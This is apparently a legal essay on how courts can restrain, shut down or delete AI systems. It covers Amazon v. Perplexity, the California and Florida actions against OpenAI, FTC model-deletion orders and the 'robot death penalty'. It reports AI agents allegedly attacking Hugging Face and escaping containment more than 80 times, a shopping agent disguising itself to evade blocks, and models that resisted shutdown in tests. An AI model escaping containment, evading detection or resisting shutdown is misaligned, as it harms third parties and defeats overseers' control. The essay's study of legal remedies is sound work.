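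An order about software can also affect people outside the original dispute. An injunction against an ordinary product generally affects only future sales, but a company that updates its products over the internet, as Tesla does with its cars, can also change the ones it has already sold. In patent and copyright cases, courts have ordered companies to send out updates that deleted infringing features from customers' devices. Such updates make an injunction far more effective, but an owner who had no part in the lawsuit, and no chance to object, may find that a robot behaves differently or has stopped working.

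### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal court has already restricted an AI shopping agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from a user's account. Amazon asked Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to last while the case continues. It barred Perplexity from accessing "Amazon's protected computer systems using AI agents", as quoted in Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon customer data it had collected this way, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026).

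Chesney ordered a result and let Perplexity decide how to achieve it, much as Lemley and Casey recommend. The company probably had an easy way to comply. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Perplexity could presumably have withheld the instructions whenever a screenshot showed an Amazon account, without changing anything on users' computers.

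In the order, Chesney defined an AI agent as any software deployed through Comet that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously perform actions" on other websites for a user. Read literally, this might include a feature that fills in a delivery address. Perplexity had compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

Perplexity would have had to show compliance by filing a declaration within 30 days of the appeals court's ruling on a temporary stay. Amazon would have had to detect any violations itself. That could have been difficult if, as Amazon alleged, Comet identified itself to websites as Google Chrome, which made the assistant look like a human customer. Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block it, and Chesney found that Perplexity had deliberately evaded the blocks, according to the International Center for Law & Economics'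 *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. An order that the assistant identify itself would have made the rest of the injunction easier to enforce.

The appeals court put the injunction on hold within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law. The judges decided that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

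Lemley and Casey worried that a court would hold an owner responsible even if the owner could not change the software. This ruling creates a similar mismatch because, under these two laws, Comet's users are the ones who access Amazon, but Perplexity controls how the assistant works. Amazon would have to sue its own customers to get a court order under these laws that stops the shopping. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman suggests that courts will now look more closely at how the makers of such agents help their users, and that at some undefined point the maker will count as the one acting.

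The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Lemley and Casey had similarly warned against shutting down new systems too quickly. On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

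*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law. This makes sense because the appeals court had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon has blocked Muse, Meta's shopping assistant, without waiting for a judge, so a website may not need an injunction to keep out an agent it can recognize.

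### California v. OpenAI

A website's defenses help less against an agent that breaks in. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The state alleges that in July about 700 of the company's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole public shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

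California wants the court to stop the alleged nuisance, order restoration or disgorgement, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attacker. If each one counts, the penalty is about $44 million. The state also alleges that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). If each escape is one violation, the penalty for those is more than $200,000.

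The request for an order is harder to assess. California wants OpenAI to change its business practices, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop some of the company's practices. The federal rule that injunctions must be specific doesn't govern a California state court, but OpenAI would still need to know what it had to do, and an order to "stop the nuisance" would be little clearer than one to "obey the law".

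Ordering a result also works less well here than for self-driving cars. A judge can tolerate a 0.2% chance that a pedestrian steps out, but could hardly allow OpenAI a set number of break-ins each year. If the court prohibited all break-ins, OpenAI could not prove in advance that it would comply. An order about method would be easier to follow and to check. The court might require that no agent in testing can connect to a computer outside the company's own network. But this would interfere with research that needs the live internet, and it would put the judge in charge of engineering details that Lemley and Casey wanted to leave to the company.

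Someone would also have to detect violations. Hugging Face could reconstruct the July attack from its own logs, but outsiders cannot see an escape that never reaches their systems. California says it learned of the 80 incidents because OpenAI told the attorney general's office privately. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that accusation is true, a declaration from OpenAI would be weak evidence of compliance, and the court would need an independent inspector with access to the company's testing logs.

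## When should a court have an AI system shut down or deleted?

If no other order can make a system behave acceptably, a court could take it out of use for good. Lemley and Casey call this the "robot death penalty". They would allow it when a robot does unjustified harm that nobody can stop, either because nobody understands how it works or because the harm cannot be separated from its programming. A shutdown order is blunt but easy to understand, and once the robot is out of use, engineers can run tests that would have disrupted its normal work.

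Courts could probably order an AI system shut down or deleted even if its owner objects. They already order pets killed for repeatedly attacking others, and they can shut down unreasonably dangerous machines. Lemley and Casey mention a court that ordered a robot beheaded. The law requires far more care before a person is executed or imprisoned, because a robot's owner stands to lose only property. The owner is still entitled to due process, including a fair chance to contest the order.

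Lemley and Casey want strong evidence that a system does more harm than good before a court shuts it down, and they would use any less intrusive solution first. A court should also consider what would be lost, because a robot that learns for itself may develop useful and harmful behavior together, and shutting it down removes both. If competing robots can do the same work, the loss is small, and Lemley and Casey would probably shut down a robot that falls below the standard of care.

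Suppose a fleet of delivery robots provides $10 million of benefits a year and causes $4 million of harm. If nothing could replace the fleet, shutting it down would mean a net loss of $6 million a year. But if a rival could provide $9 million of those benefits with only $1 million of harm, a shutdown would give up $1 million of benefits to avoid $3 million of harm, a net gain of $2 million a year. Repairing the fleet and keeping it in service may be better still. If driving more slowly would cut the harm to $1 million and reduce the benefits by $500,000, the net gain would be $2.5 million a year.

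Courts will rarely have such figures, especially for a new system whose benefits lie mostly in the future. Partly for this reason, Lemley and Casey think courts should rarely order shutdowns, since each order ends a line of innovation. They also expect the market and ordinary remedies to deal with most bad robots first. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline without a court order.

AI systems that cause harm seem to be stopped only rarely. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In about 80% of these, no technical cutoff, company decision, or order from a court or regulator stopped the system. For harms such as deepfakes and biased risk scores, someone often had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority, while for vehicles and robots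 the technical means were usually missing. Many harms call for something milder than a shutdown, such as a correction, so the 80% figure doesn't show that courts should have shut down all those systems.

### One robot or every copy

If faulty code makes a delivery robot hit someone, it makes little sense to switch off that robot and leave identical ones running. Lemley and Casey therefore use "shutdown" to mean destroying all copies of the code, although the company could still sell robots that run on different code. They make an exception for manufacturing defects, so if one batch of robots has bad brakes, a court need only shut down that batch.

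Some fleets also learn together. Tesla's cars share data, so what happens to one car can change how the others drive. If such a "hive mind" goes wrong, Lemley and Casey would take every car out of service unless engineers can identify and isolate the faulty input. Isolating it may be difficult for the same reasons that unlearning is.

Destroying every copy would also stop engineers from studying what went wrong, which a shutdown allows. A court could avoid this by having someone keep a copy under seal. That would also make the penalty reversible, which Lemley and Casey note is possible for robots but not for people. For a self-learning robot, they suggest restoring a version that worked and changing it so that it doesn't develop the same way again. Suppose a customer service agent behaved well until June and then picked up abusive language from its users. Restoring the June version would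 remove that language but also everything useful the agent has learned since, and the same users could teach it the abusive language again.

Aviation regulators have long grounded aircraft temporarily. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second fatal crash and before anyone had formally established the cause. It let the planes fly again from November 2020, once they had received specified repairs. A court could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a temporary stop than for destruction, because it can lift a stop it ordered by mistake. However, only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when a stopped system may resume.

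Even a temporary stop can be dangerous. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a locomotive that had caught fire on a parked oil train. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. Perez uses the disaster to show that the law must also deal with the condition a system is left in after it is stopped. A judge who shuts down software that runs a power grid would have to decide what will run the grid instead.

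### Owners and robots with rights

A shutdown is fully effective only if it reaches every copy, but courts generally can't take property from people outside the case without due process. Lemley and Casey would let a court stop further sales and order updates that change a robot's behavior, preferably ones that owners can refuse. The company could probably also end remote support for the robot. But they think an "upgrade" whose real purpose is to make a robot useless to its buyer goes too far. A household robot could therefore remain in thousands of homes after a court had found its code too dangerous to sell.

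Many AI models run on the developer's own computers, so a court can stop them without touching customers' property, though customers still lose the service. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method and had fully restored access by July 1. There was therefore a less intrusive solution, but it took almost three weeks to put in place.

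Lemley and Casey also consider whether the law might one day give robots rights. Corporations have legal rights without being people, and animals have a few rights too. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has pointed out that anyone can already give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Lemley and Casey think future rights are most plausible for unique robots with learned behavior, and might include a right not to be shut down without due process. Under Lemley and Casey's other conditions, society would also lose the most if these robots were shut down.

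### Deleting a model because of its data or its use

US regulators have developed a similar remedy, model deletion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a company it accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine later settlements that included it. Because the companies agreed to those terms, the settlements are weak evidence of what a court would order after a contested trial.

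One of them, from 2021, concerned Everalbum, whose photo app had collected users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had trained a face recognition model on the pictures, so deleting only the pictures would have let it keep the model. Perez quotes the FTC's order, which also covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information. The company had 90 days to comply.

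In December 2023, the FTC brought a case accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using a facial recognition system that another company had supplied. Rite Aid accepted a different combination of remedies. It had to delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models derived from them, and could not use facial recognition in its stores for five years. Lee points out that these models may not include the one Rite Aid had used unfairly. The five-year ban was therefore more certain to stop the harm.

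Lee distinguishes between deleting a model because someone obtained its training data illegally and deleting it because its use causes harm. Everalbum's case is of the first kind and follows the old principle that wrongdoers should not profit from their wrongs. Deletion for harmful use is more like a product recall. Lemley and Casey's shutdown order is of this second kind, since their conditions for it depend on what a system does. Those conditions would not justify deleting a harmless and useful model merely because of where its data came from.

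Deleting a trained model may still be justified as a deterrent. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, argues that companies will find illegal data collection worthwhile if they lose only the data and keep the trained model.

 ​Suppose a license for the data costs $5 million, while a company that takes the data illegally has a 40% chance of paying a $2 million penalty. Its expected cost is $800,000, so it comes out $4.2 million ahead. If it would also lose a model that cost $20 million to train, the expected cost is

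0.4 × $22 million = $8.8 million,

and the license is cheaper. But the size of this deterrent depends on the cost of training, which may bear no relation to the harm. A company that misused a handful of photos could lose the same $20 million.

Lee's main objection is that many firms share one supply chain, so deleting a model can hurt other firms and leave the wrongdoer largely unaffected. For example, a broker might illegally collect medical images and sell them for $1 million to a developer, which trains a model that thirty clinics use. Deleting the model would hurt the developer and the clinics, but the broker would keep its $1 million. Deleting a model because someone used it harmfully can cause a similar problem. If a landlord used a general-purpose model to screen out Black tenants, destroying the model would take it away from every other customer, and the landlord could switch to a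 competitor's. Lee therefore wants courts and regulators to match the remedy to the harm, consider its effects on the whole supply chain, and have more remedies to choose from.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes several remedies short of destruction for copyright cases. If the infringing material affected only one component of a model, a court could order the developer to disable that component until it has been rebuilt. A court could also ban the model for as long as lawful development would have taken, to remove the head start the developer gained by infringing. Alternatively, it could allow the model to stay in use in return for a royalty. A court would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as when the infringement is willful and continued, or when nobody can remove the infringing material from the model.

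### Copies that survive

A court that orders deletion also has to find out whether it happened. Everalbum and Rite Aid each had to confirm deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and Perez considers this reliance on the company's word the central difficulty. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are quick to copy, and further training can make a copy hard to recognize. An agency may learn how to check by supervising a company for years, but a court that issues a single order may have neither the access nor the expertise to do so.

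Banning the use of a model avoids the need to prove that no copy exists, but someone still has to notice violations. In a store, for example, people can see the cameras but may not be able to see the software that analyzes the pictures. The company can also start using the model again when the ban ends.

Deletion achieves much less once a developer has published the weights, because the developer can download the model again the next day. A ban on using or selling the model would do more to take away the developer's benefit from it, but neither order binds strangers who already have copies. A court or legislature might instead require the few websites where most people look for models to remove it. Perez describes a similar approach in the *Google Spain* case, where the European Union's highest court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name while the original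 pages stayed online. Removing a model from major websites would keep it from casual users, but not from anyone determined to find it.

Lemley and Casey assumed that a machine would probably not put its own survival first. Recent tests only partly support this assumption, because some leading models have resisted shutdown. Perez therefore wants authorities to be able to cut a system off through the computing infrastructure it runs on, without relying on the system's cooperation.

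### Florida's request against OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The injunction would bar the company from building new models unless independent safeguards are in place, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June. A federal judge sent the case back to state court earlier in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

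Florida also wants the court to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, Stan reports.

Adults could go on using ChatGPT under this order, and the limit on development concerns models that don't exist yet. The order is therefore not a shutdown order in Lemley and Casey's sense. Their conditions for a shutdown are still a useful test, because the order could keep a new system from ever being used.

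Florida's evidence of harm includes the attack on Hugging Face, another on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a ban that applied only to released models would not have prevented it. But Lemley and Casey would also ask about the benefits, which nobody can measure for a model that OpenAI has not built.

A court may also have a less intrusive option, such as keeping experimental agents off the live internet. Florida's request would allow this, since OpenAI could continue its work with independent guardrails. The judge would have to specify who counts as independent and what the guardrails must prevent.

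If rival companies can build similar models, OpenAI's model has little unique value, and the public loses little when OpenAI stops. But stopping OpenAI alone prevents little harm if the rivals' agents escape too.

A 2010 case shows how a court might react to a broad ban. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Perez recounts that a federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium" because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second moratorium with the same effect. OpenAI could similarly argue that failures in some of its agents don't prove that every future model will be dangerous. Florida could answer that it is asking for safeguards, not a complete halt.

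Florida also argues that OpenAI has in effect agreed to the order, writing in its motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The phrase refers to recent calls by AI executives to slow down. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, endorsed a proposal for outside evaluators and coordinated checks on new models. But a company can support a slowdown that also applies to its competitors without agreeing to stop alone.

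In mid-November 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation.
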